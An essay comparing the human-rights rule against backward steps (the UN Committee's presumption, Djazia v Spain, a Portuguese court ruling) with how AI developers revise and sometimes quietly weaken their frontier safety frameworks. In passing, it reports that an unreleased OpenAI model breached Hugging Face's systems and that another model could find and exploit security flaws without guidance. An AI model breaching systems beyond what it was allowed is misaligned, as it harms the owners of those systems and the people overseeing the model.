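# Whether the human-rights rule against backward steps can stop AI developers from quietly weakening their safety commitments

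## The treaty rule and the company policies being compared

Non-retrogression is a presumption in international human rights law that a state may not lower the level of health care, housing, schooling or social security it has achieved for its people unless it can justify doing so. A United Nations committee drew the presumption from a 1966 treaty. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies, generally known as safety frameworks, on how they will test those models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. The companies revise these policies, sometimes making them less demanding. Whether a rule like the one for states could restrain such revisions depends on details of the treaty and the policies.

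### The Covenant and its Committee

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966; ICESCR or "the Covenant") in December 1966, and it came into force in January 1976. Articles 6 to 15 set out the rights to work and to fair conditions of work, to join a trade union, to social security, to protection of the family, to adequate food, clothing and housing, to health, to education, and to a share in cultural life and the benefits of science. Only states can join. The Covenant had 173 parties on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

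The central duty is in Article 2(1), under which each state undertakes to use its available resources as fully as it can to move towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. Lawyers call this progressive realisation. It is looser than the duty in the companion treaty on civil and political rights, which obliges states to respect and ensure those rights at once. No government can build a complete health service in a year, and the Covenant sets no deadline for doing so.

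The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR, or "the Committee") monitors how states carry out the treaty. The UN's Economic and Social Council set it up in 1985 to take over monitoring work that the treaty had given to the Council, according to Refworld's *About UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR)*. It has eighteen members. The Council elects them for four years from a list of people nominated by the states, and they sit as individual experts, according to the entry *Committee on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights* in an online guide to humanitarian law. A state must report to the Committee within two years of joining the treaty and every five years after that. The Committee examines each report and replies with "concluding observations", which set out its concerns and recommendations. It also decides some complaints. In 2024, it reviewed 13 state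 reports and decided three complaints on their merits, according to ECOSOC's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. At that pace, reviewing all 173 parties once would take about thirteen years.

The Committee also publishes general comments, which interpret the Covenant for all its parties. Asia Pacific Forum's *Defending Dignity*, a manual for national human rights institutions, describes these comments as authoritative but not legally binding, and the same is true of the concluding observations. The presumption against backward steps comes from one of the general comments, and no article of the Covenant mentions such steps.

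The rule addresses a weakness in article 2(1), which sets no deadline and so is easy to evade. A poor state with few clinics may be doing all it can, while a rich one with many may be doing much less than it could, so the number of clinics on a given day shows little about whether either is meeting its duty. Backward steps are easier to judge, because a state that closes clinics it could afford to keep open has moved away from the goal it undertook to approach. The Committee made this point in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It accepted progressive realisation as "a necessary flexibility device" but insisted that states move towards the goal as fast and as effectively as they can. It then added a sentence saying that "deliberately retrogressive measures" would require the most careful consideration, and that the state would have to justify them fully in light of all the Covenant rights and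 the resources available to it. Warwick's *Unwinding Retrogression* traces the whole doctrine to that one sentence and calls it a most inauspicious beginning. The criteria for justifying such measures came later.

The next paragraph of the same comment introduces the minimum core, a basic level of each right that the Committee expects every state to secure, such as essential food, primary health care or basic shelter. A state that leaves a significant number of people without these is, on the face of it, failing to meet its obligations. It can cite a lack of resources as a defence only if it shows that it made every effort to use what it had. The minimum core is roughly the same for every state, whereas the presumption against backward steps applies to whatever level a state has already reached, so a state that has achieved more has more to justify if it lets that level fall.

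### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risk from its most capable models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change between versions, identifies three operative parts. A framework defines capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous. It commits the developer to evaluations, which test whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also states what the developer will do if a model crosses one.

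Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore designated Astra Critical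 for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

The other two frameworks that matter most here are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have rewritten their documents since first publishing them. The dates below come from Zhu's collection, which runs to September 2026.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Latest version collected | Numbered or labelled versions |
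|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4 (July 2026) | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) | 4 |

These three first versions came out before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google DeepMind's only days before. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Zhu counts twelve developers with a framework after Seoul. METR, the research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, lists the same twelve in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve are the three above and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

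METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve documents, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Each developer writes its own framework and revises it when it sees fit. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's policy as a living document that it expects to keep changing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It had just concluded that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore redrafting its rules in the same weeks that it was deciding how they applied to its strongest model. There may be excellent reasons for that, since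 a threshold's faults show when a developer first encounters it, but that is also when the developer has most to gain from weaker rules.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. Some developers have responded with a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation", including for internal practices that go further than the law requires.

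### The comparison as an argument

No published work appears to apply the Covenant's rule to AI developers, so the comparison has no advocate whose wording has to be respected. Nor does it need the claim that a safety framework protects a Covenant right. It borrows the form of the rule, in which whoever lowers a standard has to justify lowering it. Put together from the two sets of documents, the argument has five premises:

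1. Someone can identify a step back, by comparing a framework with an earlier version that serves as the baseline.
2. Someone can make the developer justify the step by stated criteria.
3. The rule reaches companies as well as states.
4. A framework binds the developer that made it.
5. Some authority can examine the developer's reasons and act on them.

If all five hold, a developer may not weaken a safety commitment unless it can justify the change to somebody else's satisfaction.

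For states, the Covenant system supplies each premise, though some only weakly. The level of protection already reached is the baseline, and the Committee has stated criteria. Ratification supplies the third and fourth premises, because a state that joins is both subject to the rule and bound by the text. The fifth is weak, because the Committee can examine states but cannot compel them. *General comment No. 3* lets each state choose the means that suit it, but reserves to the Committee the final judgment on whether the state has taken all appropriate measures. A developer also chooses its own means, but nothing in the framework model itself gives an outsider the final judgment on them.

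A developer's framework is more like a country's housing or health legislation than like the Covenant, because the developer can amend it alone, as a parliament can amend legislation. The Covenant stands above that legislation, and a parliament cannot amend it, since article 29 requires the approval of the General Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the parties. A state that cuts a housing programme is therefore still bound by the Covenant, whereas a developer that edits its framework has no other text binding it unless a law or a contract applies.

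A second gap is that the Committee derived the presumption from a duty to progress, and the frameworks contain no general equivalent of that duty. METR found that all twelve state an intention to update, but an update can strengthen or weaken a commitment. Applying the presumption to developers therefore requires another basis, perhaps that governments and the public relied on the earlier promise.

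The legal argument depends on the third and fourth premises, and either could be false while the other is true. International human rights law might apply to companies in some way without making their own policies binding. A company's promise might also bind it under contract or consumer law even if no human rights rule applied to it. If either premise is false, the argument cannot show that the existing rule already forbids what a developer did.

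The rule against backward steps may still work as a model for legislation, because a statute can bind companies as ratification binds states. A legislature can name the companies covered, order them to keep to what they publish, and create an authority to review their reasons for changing it, though it must staff that authority with people who understand the subject. But if nobody can tell whether a redrafted threshold is lower than the old one, or whether a developer's reasons are good, a statute will not make it possible. A failure of either of these first two premises would damage the legislative version as badly as the legal one.

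### Weakening, and weakening quietly

Two complaints about developers' revisions are easy to confuse. One is that the developer has made a commitment less demanding, and the other is that it did so without telling anyone. Zhu gives a clear example of each.

Meta's framework of February 2025 ruled out the external release of any model that Meta's evaluations placed at "high" risk. The April 2026 version allows deployment if Meta has put mitigations in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or below. Zhu classes the change as a weakening, although the commitment was also strengthened in some respect. Meta's own changelog records that the measure for the high threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

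OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the beta version of December 2023, included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Version 2 has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in version 2's changelog mentions this change, so a reader would have to compare the two texts to find it. Zhu calls this kind of change silent, but says the word describes the public record and implies nothing about motive. The omission from the changelog may have been an oversight.

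OpenAI would have broken a rule that required developers to list every change, but Meta would not have. Such a rule would also allow any weakening, however reckless, that the developer listed. Non-retrogression restricts the weakening itself. A government that cuts a benefit after a public debate and vote must still justify the cut to the Committee. By the same logic, Meta's openness about its change would not settle whether the change was warranted.

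The two remedies are connected, though, because nobody can demand reasons for a change they have not seen. This matters more for AI developers than for states. A government can hardly hide a pension cut for long, because pensioners notice. Softening a sentence in a safety framework, by contrast, takes nothing from anyone at first, and may have an effect only when a dangerous model reaches the threshold in question. Until then, comparing the texts is often the only way to discover the change.

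## The presumption against backward steps and who must justify them

The Committee's 1990 sentence on "deliberately retrogressive measures" contains no presumption and does not assign the burden of proof. Ben Warwick, a lecturer in law at Birmingham, notes in *Unwinding Retrogression* that the sentence is 47 words long, while the next paragraph has 255 words on the minimum core. He suggests it could be read as little more than stern words for states that were moving too slowly. The Committee did not return to the idea until 1999.

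In *General comment No. 3*, the Committee also asked states for specific information on any instance in which they had weakened or significantly changed constitutional provisions on these rights. A state that complied would disclose such changes whether or not it could justify them. But the request covers only constitutions, and governments normally cut benefits through ordinary laws or budgets.

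### From a sentence to a burden of proof

The presumption dates from General Comment 13, on the right to education, which the Committee adopted in 1999 and which appears in the UN's *Compilation of General Comments and General Recommendations* (2008). It states "a strong presumption of impermissibility of any retrogressive measures" for education and the other Covenant rights. A state that deliberately takes a backward step has the burden of proving that it first considered all the alternatives with the greatest care, and that the Covenant rights as a whole justify the step, given full use of its available resources. The Committee's footnote for this passage cites the 1990 sentence, which contains neither a presumption nor a burden of proof.

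In November 2007, the Committee adopted the UN's *General comment no. 19, The right to social security (art. 9)* (2008). It repeated the presumption and the burden in nearly the same words and then listed what it would look at when a state tried to discharge that burden:

1. whether the state had a reasonable justification;
2. whether it examined the alternatives comprehensively;
3. whether the affected groups genuinely took part in examining the proposal and the alternatives;
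4. whether the measure discriminates, directly or indirectly;
5. whether it will have a sustained impact on the right, have an unreasonable impact on rights that people have already acquired, or leave anyone without the minimum essential level of social security;
6. whether the measure went through an independent review at national level.

Factors 2, 3 and 6 concern how the state reached its decision. A government cannot easily repair a failure on these afterwards, because tenants consulted after a cut had no part in examining the proposal. The Committee did not weight the factors or say whether a state that fails one can still succeed.

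Another paragraph of *General comment no. 19* requires a state, before interfering with anyone's social security, to consult the people affected, give them reasonable notice, and disclose full information about the proposal in good time. The state must also give them a legal remedy and help in using it. A state that cut a benefit without telling anyone would therefore be in breach even if it had an excellent reason for the cut.

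### The order of proof

Warwick breaks the 1990 sentence into five questions, to be taken in order:

1. Is the measure a backward one, or one that halts progress?
2. Is the state using the maximum of its available resources?
3. Did the state take the measure deliberately?
4. Did it take the measure after careful consideration?
5. Can it justify the measure by reference to the Covenant rights as a whole?

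A "no" at question 4 or 5 makes the measure an impermissible backward step. A "no" at question 2 can put the state in breach of its separate duty under article 2(1) to use its resources fully. A "no" at question 3 helps the state, because the doctrine covers only deliberate backward steps.

On this analysis, the six factors of 2007 form a sixth step. In principle that helps people who complain about a cut, since a measure that passes the first five steps can still fail the sixth. Warwick doubts that it helps them in practice, because the Committee rarely goes through the steps in order. The first five become preliminaries to a general weighing of factors, and a longer list of factors makes a violation harder to show.

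The 1990 sentence didn't specify who must prove each point, and Warwick infers that the complainant would have had to prove most of them. An outsider would have had almost no chance on question 4, which required proving that a ministry did not think carefully. Under the 2007 version, the state has to prove everything except that a backward step occurred and that it was deliberate. The argument for placing this burden on the state is that it has the documents and the analysts. That argument applies at least as strongly to an AI developer, which holds the test results and internal discussions behind any change to its safety framework.

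Even so, it is unclear exactly how heavy the burden is. The Committee has never explained what "strong" adds to the presumption, and in some general comments it wrote only that states should "in principle" not take retrogressive measures. It also has not said whether a state must only produce evidence or must persuade the Committee. A state that only has to produce evidence can meet the burden by filing a long report, while a state that has to persuade loses whenever the Committee remains unsure.

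The Optional Protocol, a separate 2008 treaty, allows individuals to bring complaints against the states that have joined it. Under Article 8(4), the Committee must consider whether the state's steps were reasonable and bear in mind that a state may choose among a range of policies. A reasonableness test normally gives the state some benefit of the doubt, which a strong presumption against backward steps would remove. Warwick found it difficult to predict how the Committee would combine the two.

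### Guarantees on paper and enjoyment in fact

Question 1, whether a measure is backward, can be answered in two ways. The usual terms come from Aoife Nolan, Nicholas Lusiani and Christian Courtis, in *Two steps forward, no steps back* (2014). Normative retrogression concerns "steps backwards in terms of legal, de jure guarantees", and empirical retrogression is "de facto, empirical backsliding in the effective enjoyment of the rights". In Warwick's housing example, a state commits normative retrogression if it repeals a law guaranteeing social housing, and empirical retrogression if it keeps the law but lets the need for housing outgrow the supply.

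Normative retrogression is much easier to prove than empirical retrogression. A lawyer can compare the old text with the new one before the change has hurt anyone, and can even assess a draft bill. Proving empirical retrogression takes years of data, some of which a state may prefer not to collect, and an argument that the state caused the decline. In *Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017), the Committee found empirical retrogression in Spain's protection of the right to housing, but it had unusually plentiful evidence.

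Warwick would extend the paper test beyond legislation to budgets, strategies, policies and programmes. One example is a government that promises funding and withdraws the promise before allocating any money. Nobody has lost a payment they were receiving, so data on enjoyment would show almost no change, yet the state has lowered its commitment. A softened safety commitment would need the same test because it too may do no measurable harm until much later.

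Comparing laws or budgets on paper can also mislead. Repealing a law may look like a backward step even if a newer law or court decisions had already made it redundant, and a smaller budget may reflect a smaller need. Warwick worries that, because cases based on paper comparisons are so much easier to win, the doctrine will become an exercise in legal argument, detached from the people whose lives have got worse.

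### What has to be deliberate

The Committee has never settled whether "deliberately" in the 1990 sentence means that the state took the measure on purpose, whatever result it expected, or that the state intended the measure to lower protection. Warwick reports that scholars lean towards the second meaning, as do the Limburg Principles, guidelines that experts drew up in the 1980s for interpreting the Covenant.

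The second meaning would make violations very hard to prove. British governments enacted austerity on purpose from 2009 onwards, through laws, policies and budgets. They maintained throughout that it was justified and disputed evidence that it did harm. Warwick knows of no public evidence that any of them intended to harm people's living standards. It might be enough that a charity had warned a minister of the likely effects, or that someone had raised them in parliament, but the Committee has given no guidance on this. It also hasn't said who bears the burden of proof here, so the complainant probably will.

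The second meaning also clashes with question 4, because it makes carelessness a defence at question 3 when it would be a fault at question 4. A state that carefully studied how a cut would affect tenants has a good answer to question 4, but its studies show that it knew the cut was a backward step. A state that never studied the effects can say that it didn't intend a backward step.

The first meaning avoids this and suits company policies better. A developer that publishes a new version of its framework has done so on purpose, and anyone can verify that. Whether its staff meant to lower a standard is harder to establish, because the evidence would be in internal messages that outsiders seldom see. But the first meaning also makes the word nearly useless as a filter, since governments and companies hardly ever publish a policy by accident.

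### Cuts below the minimum core

The Committee considers a state's reasons for most backward steps, but it treats steps that breach the minimum core more strictly. In General Comment 14, on health (2000), it wrote that any retrogressive measure incompatible with the core obligations "constitutes a violation", and it has used similar language in several later comments. Warwick calls this a form of strict liability, meaning the state is responsible whatever its reasons.

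In *General comment no. 19*, the Committee set the core for social security at benefits that secure at least essential health care, basic shelter and housing, water and sanitation, food, and the most basic education. The comment is less strict where it keeps the lack-of-resources defence from 1990 and where it lists the loss of the minimum under the fifth factor, as though that loss were one consideration among several. The most sensible way to reconcile these passages seems to be that poverty can excuse a state that has never reached the minimum but not one that chooses to take it away, though the Committee does not say this explicitly.

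### A housing subsidy cut in half

To see how the steps work together, suppose a state's social security system pays 100,000 low-income households 400 euros a month towards their rent. A new budget law cuts the payment to 200 euros, which saves the state 240 million euros a year, and a tenants' association complains.

| Step | Who must prove it | What the proof might be |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The measure is backward | The association | The old law and the new one, side by side |
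| 2. The state is using all its available resources | The state | Public accounts showing no unspent reserves, and reasons for not raising taxes |
| 3. The measure was deliberate | Unsettled; probably the association | The vote on the budget law, or evidence that ministers intended to leave tenants worse off |
| 4. The state carefully considered all the alternatives | The state | Costed options from before the decision |
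| 5. The Covenant rights as a whole justify it | The state | Evidence that the money protected something more urgent, such as primary health care |
| 6. The six factors | The state | Records of consultation, a study of who loses most, forecasts of evictions, an independent review |

If "deliberate" has its first meaning, the association needs only two laws and the record of a vote to do its part. If it has the second, the case may end at step 3, with ministers explaining that they wanted to "target support better".

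At step 5, the state cannot justify the cut by citing the 240 million euros alone. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which deals with austerity, says that savings or fiscal discipline alone do not justify a cut. A state has to show that events beyond its control reduced its resources, and that it therefore had to trim better-off people's benefits to maintain protection for more vulnerable people. Halving the subsidy for every household, including the poorest, would fail that test, but reducing it only for the highest-income households might pass.

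Suppose the state has good answers at steps 2 to 5 and an independent auditor approved its figures, but it never consulted any tenants. It fails the third factor and perhaps no other. The High Commissioner called participation "highly relevant" to whether a measure is permissible, but that does not settle whether a lack of participation is enough to make the measure impermissible. If a significant number of households can no longer afford even basic shelter, however, the state has breached the minimum core, and on the strict approach none of its other answers can justify the measure.

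If the state had left the subsidy at 400 euros while rents doubled, tenants might suffer just as much, but the result would be very different. The association would have no change in the law to point to, would need several years of evidence on rents and evictions, and would have to argue at step 3 that doing nothing was a deliberate measure.

### The letter of 2012

In May 2012, more than four years into the financial crisis, the Committee's chairperson, Ariranga Pillay, wrote to every state party on the Committee's behalf. The letter accepted that some adjustments to Covenant rights are "at times inevitable" and set four requirements for any policy that makes them. The policy must last only as long as the crisis. It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm Covenant rights more. It must not discriminate, and it must include every possible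 measure, such as tax changes, to stop disadvantaged groups from being disproportionately affected. It must also identify the minimum core and protect it at all times.

Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, argues that these requirements made backward steps easier to justify. The letter does not mention consultation, independent review or the burden of proof. Only two of its tests are specific to backward steps, because the bans on discrimination and on breaching the core bind states anyway. Those two tests resemble the ones in treaties on civil and political rights that let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency. The Covenant has no such clause, and arguably never needed one, because progressive realisation already allows for hard times. The letter thus gave states a second kind of flexibility without the usual safeguards, since it did not define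 a crisis or specify who declares one, when it ends, or who reviews the measures afterwards.

Warwick also finds the necessity test ambiguous. Read literally, it requires a state to choose the policy that does the least harm to Covenant rights. That is stricter than the "reasonable justification" of 2007, and if the Committee had applied it that way, the complaint that the letter was too lenient would be much weaker. But Warwick thinks the Committee more probably meant that a measure should be necessary and proportionate to the economic crisis, with due regard for rights. A state could then weigh housing against economic growth, and a large enough economic benefit could justify overriding the right. In its observations on Iceland later that year, the Committee asked only for measures to be "necessary and proportionate" and dropped the explanation, which supports this looser reading.

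Under the letter, a permanent cut affecting the tenants in the example would fail automatically, whereas in 2007 the Committee treated lasting impact only as a factor to consider. But a three-year cut could pass even if the state had not consulted any tenants and no independent body had reviewed it.

The letter's authority is uncertain. The Committee adopts its general comments as a body, and some scholars doubt that a chairperson's letter counts even as soft law (standards that carry influence without binding anyone). The Committee nevertheless reminded ten states of the letter or repeated its wording to them, out of the 54 it examined between the letter and Warwick's article.

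A year after the letter, the High Commissioner, who heads a separate UN office, combined the letter's tests with those of 2007. The combined list includes the letter's four requirements and also requires a compelling state interest, the exhaustion of less restrictive alternatives and genuine participation. It puts the burden of proof back on the state but leaves out independent review. In 2013, a government considering a cut to a housing subsidy had three lists of tests to consult, all issued by UN bodies since 2007.

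### Ten versions and four models

Warwick counted nine versions of the doctrine in *Unwinding Retrogression*, and ten in a later article, *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025), which sorts them into four conceptual models. Warwick (2025), in *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression*, summarises the models:

- **Component.** "Retrogression" is just the name for a failure to progress quickly and effectively enough. It adds no new duty.
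- **Corollary.** Non-retrogression is roughly the reverse side of the duty to progress. It has some identity of its own, but that duty still limits its scope.
- **Composite.** Non-retrogression combines several Covenant duties and principles, and is more independent of any one of them.
- **Un-coupled.** Non-retrogression is a new duty, and one cannot satisfactorily trace its content to the articles of the Covenant.

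The choice of model matters for applying the rule to AI developers. The component and corollary models depend on a duty to progress, which safety frameworks generally lack. The composite model depends on duties that the Covenant places on states, such as using the maximum of available resources, and each of these would need a substitute that fits developers. The un-coupled model is the easiest to apply because it depends on none of these duties. For the same reason, it is the hardest to defend as what the treaty requires, so anyone who relies on it can claim little of the Covenant's authority for the rule.

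Lawyers are already trying to bring the principle into other legal systems. *Recalibrating Human Rights in Europe* calls for it to "awaken" at the European Court of Human Rights, as part of a study of how the court has responded to populist and illiberal governments. Warwick argues that the principle lacks an "essence", a settled purpose that would guide the Committee when it restates the principle. Warwick also argues that the resulting confusion discourages other courts from borrowing the principle and distorts it when they do.

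The confusion is a smaller problem for a legislature than for a litigant. A legislature can adopt the burden of proof and the six factors from 2007, define "deliberate" to mean only that the developer made the change on purpose, and specify what happens when a developer fails one factor. A litigant who argues that the existing rule already binds a developer cannot settle these points itself. The developer's lawyers can reply that the 2012 letter is the more recent statement, or that the rule follows only from a duty to progress that their client never had, and they can cite the Committee's own texts for either reply.

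## What the presumption has achieved against states

When *Unwinding Retrogression* was written, the Committee had decided five individual complaints on their merits, and only one decision mentioned retrogression. That case, *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017), is a good test of the presumption because the complainants could point to a large backward step with a known date and price, and Spain had more than two years to justify it.

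### The eviction and the housing sale

Mohamed Ben Djazia had rented a room in a Madrid apartment since 1998. Naouel Bellili joined him there when they married in 2009, and they had children in 2010 and 2012. Between 1999 and 2011, he applied unsuccessfully 13 times for housing from the Madrid Housing Institute, the region's public landlord, according to CESCR's *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017). His unemployment benefit ended in June 2012, and the couple could no longer pay their rent. Their landlady had already told him that she would not renew the lease. When it ran out that August, they stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

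The landlady sued, and in May 2013 a judge ordered the eviction. Spanish law did not clearly allow the judge to delay it until the family had somewhere to live. The judge therefore asked social services to report within 20 days on how they would protect the children. The judge repeated the request in July, but the Committee found no record of a timely answer. The eviction went ahead on 3 October 2013. The family spent ten days in an emergency shelter and four days in their car before an acquaintance took them in for several weeks.

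That same year, the Housing Institute sold 2,935 homes and some other property to a private company for €201 million, saying it had to balance the budget. GI-ESCR, which campaigns for these rights, reports in *Tenants’ right to adequate housing is recognized by the UN Committee* that the Institute had owned 20,600 homes, so it sold about one in seven. The city's own housing company sold 1,860 of its 4,700. The Institute awarded its contract on 29 August 2013, according to BOCM's *Decreto 85/2025* (2025), a regional government decree. On the same day, a city social worker told Ben Djazia in writing that the city could pay for one month in a rented room.

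The sale mattered to the case because Spain argued in its defence that it had done all it could with the resources it had. The sale did not take a home from this family, which had never lived in any of the rented homes the Institute sold.

### What Spain failed to explain

Spain argued that the eviction was a private dispute between a landlady and her tenant. It added that social services had helped the family, and that Ben Djazia's own attitude had done much to keep them poor. It also pointed out that the Housing Institute received about 8,000 applications a year and had about 260 homes to allocate in the city.

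The Committee rejected the argument that this was a private dispute, because a state must protect tenants from private parties as well as from itself. It gave little weight to Ben Djazia's attitude, since Spain did not claim that he had failed to meet any condition for public housing. On the shortage of homes, the Committee reasoned that evicting the family with no assurance of another home would violate the Covenant unless Spain convincingly showed that it had taken all reasonable measures and still could not house them.

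A government that claims a shortage of homes has to explain why it sold some. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes take a deliberately retrogressive measure, but the state must then justify it, as under the general comments. The Committee also cited the tests in its 2012 letter, including that a cut made in a crisis must be temporary, which is hard to argue for a sale. Spain's only justification for the sale was the budget, and the Committee concluded that Spain "has not convincingly explained why it was necessary".

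The Optional Protocol had left open whether its reasonableness test would weaken the presumption, and the decision partly answers that question. The test did not weaken it here, because the Committee treated the unexplained sale as a reason to find Spain's efforts inadequate. But the Committee did not work through the six factors from 2007. It did not ask whether the tenants of the 2,935 homes had a say in the sale or whether anyone independent had reviewed it.

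Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, called this the Committee's strongest finding of non-retrogression yet, but the finding was narrow. The violation was the eviction without alternative housing, and the sale was only one of the reasons Spain's excuse failed. Warwick later noted that Spain's defence also had large gaps. If Spain had produced a costed study of the alternatives, written before the sale, the Committee would have had to decide how good a justification must be, which it has rarely done.

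### What the decision changed

The Committee recommended that Spain reassess the family's housing and, if they still lacked an adequate home, provide one after consulting them. It also recommended compensation and the reimbursement of their legal costs. For the country as a whole, it made four recommendations:

- Judges should be able to consider what an eviction would do to the tenants.
- Courts and social services should coordinate, so that a court's decision does not leave someone homeless.
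- Evictions of people who cannot afford another home should go ahead only after genuine consultation and every effort to rehouse them.
- Spain should adopt a housing plan for people on low incomes, with resources, deadlines and indicators.

None of the recommendations asked Spain to recover the homes it had sold or to stop selling others.

The Committee calls its decisions on complaints "views". Under article 9 of the Optional Protocol, a state must give them due consideration and reply in writing within six months. The Committee cannot annul a law or a contract, or fine a state that disregards its views.

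A year after the decision, campaigners had formed a group to monitor Spain's compliance, according to ESCR-Net's *Promoting the right to adequate housing in Spain through UN mechanisms*. By then, the Committee had intervened in 18 other Spanish eviction cases, calling on Spain to suspend the eviction or find the family another home. The wider reforms came more slowly, and when Spain later passed a national housing law, Housing Rights Watch found that it left out most of what the UN had recommended. A later CESCR follow-up report concerns another Madrid family, who had been on the city's housing list since 2015 and still had no public home. They had reached the second reserve list in 2020 and won nothing in the housing lotteries of 2023. In that case, the Committee repeated recommendations it had made in *Ben Djazia*.

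A Madrid administrative court annulled the contract and the sale in May 2018, but because of a lawsuit that a tenant in one of the homes had filed in 2013, not because of the Committee. After three more years of litigation over its scope, the ruling covered every property that the company had not already resold to buyers in good faith. The region took back 1,721 homes and refunded €107.7 million in 2022. The company claimed €220 million in damages but settled for about €1.3 million, according to BOCM. Inspain.news reports that the case concerned the same 2,935 homes, and that the region chose not to appeal the last court order after eight years of campaigning by the affected families.

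The annulment suggests how much a remedy matters. The Committee reached its decision eleven months before the court did, but it was the court's ruling that returned 1,721 homes to public ownership. The annulment is not evidence that the presumption works, because the judge gave no grounds in the decree and the tenant sued four years before the Committee's decision.

### Reviews that come too late

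Most backward steps never lead to a complaint. The Committee normally learns of them through its periodic reviews of each state, and these reviews worked badly after the financial crisis of 2007–08. *Unwinding Retrogression* counts only nine mentions of retrogression in the Committee's concluding observations from the five years after the crisis. There were many cuts to examine, and Warwick blames the doctrine's own limitations for how rarely the Committee mentioned retrogression.

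One limitation is that the Committee has only about six hours to question each government. Reviews are supposed to take place every five years, but OECD countries waited an average of 9.7 years between their two most recent ones, and the shortest gap was 5.5 years. After a gap of average length, the Committee has about 37 minutes for each year of a government's policies on work, health, housing, education and everything else in the Covenant.

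As a result, the Committee tends to judge a crisis after it is over. On average, about five years passed between an OECD country entering recession and the Committee publishing its findings on that country. Ireland's austerity began in 2008, but the Committee did not examine the country until 2015, by which time it had had three governments. The Committee then recommended that Ireland phase out the measures. When the Committee reviewed Spain in March 2018, it noted that the country had overcome the recession (CESCR 2018). Housing Rights Watch's *Spain* reproduces the Committee's concern that austerity had undermined the right to housing there.

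The 2012 letter makes such delays more useful to governments, because a cut that ends before the review will probably count as temporary even if it lasted most of a decade.

The Committee also seldom asks governments for the justification that the presumption requires. It does not request information on retrogression in its guidelines for state reports. Before each review, the Committee sends the state a list of issues to address, and it asked about potentially retrogressive measures in three of the 207 lists available to Warwick. Two of the three went to Greece and Portugal, whose governments replied with general accounts of their situation and did not address retrogression.

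CESCR's *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016) tried to move the scrutiny earlier. It called on both the borrowing and the lending state to assess the effects on human rights before making a loan whose conditions could force a government to cut services. This would give later examiners a record made before anyone lost a benefit. But the statement came eight years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the states were to carry out the assessments themselves.

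Complaints can fill some of the gaps between reviews, but only against states that have joined the Optional Protocol, and they too have become slow. The five decisions Warwick examined took just over two years on average. In *Quintero Colobón and Colobón Zambrano v Spain*, another eviction case, the complainants wrote to the Committee in June 2019 and it decided in February 2025 (CESCR, *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol*, 2025). Most complaints are also against one country, Spain. An undated count by GI-ESCR found that 65 of the Committee's 73 decided cases were against Spain, as were 132 of the 139 pending cases. The Committee had found a violation in six of the 65.

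### A court that can strike down a law

Portugal's Constitutional Court ruled on a backward step in 1984, six years before the Committee first wrote about them. Parliament had created a national health service by law in 1979. In June 1982, the government issued a decree on district health administrations, and one of its articles repealed 46 of the health service law's 65 articles without replacing them. The decree's long preamble did not mention the repeal. In *Acórdão n.º 39/84* (1984), the Court called the provision more or less "clandestine".

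The President challenged the repeal, arguing that only parliament could make it. The Court was free to consider other grounds, and it also asked whether the health service could be abolished at all. It invited the Prime Minister to respond, but he did not. The Court then struck down the repeal. It reasoned that once the state has carried out a task the constitution sets, it also has a duty not to undo that work.

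This resembles the Committee's presumption, but the Court had a firmer text because Portugal's constitution specifically required a national health service, while the Covenant lets states choose their own means. The repeal is also the closest parallel among these cases to an unannounced change in a safety framework. The government published the full text of the decree, as a developer does with its framework, but a reader who relied on the government's account of it would have missed the most important change.

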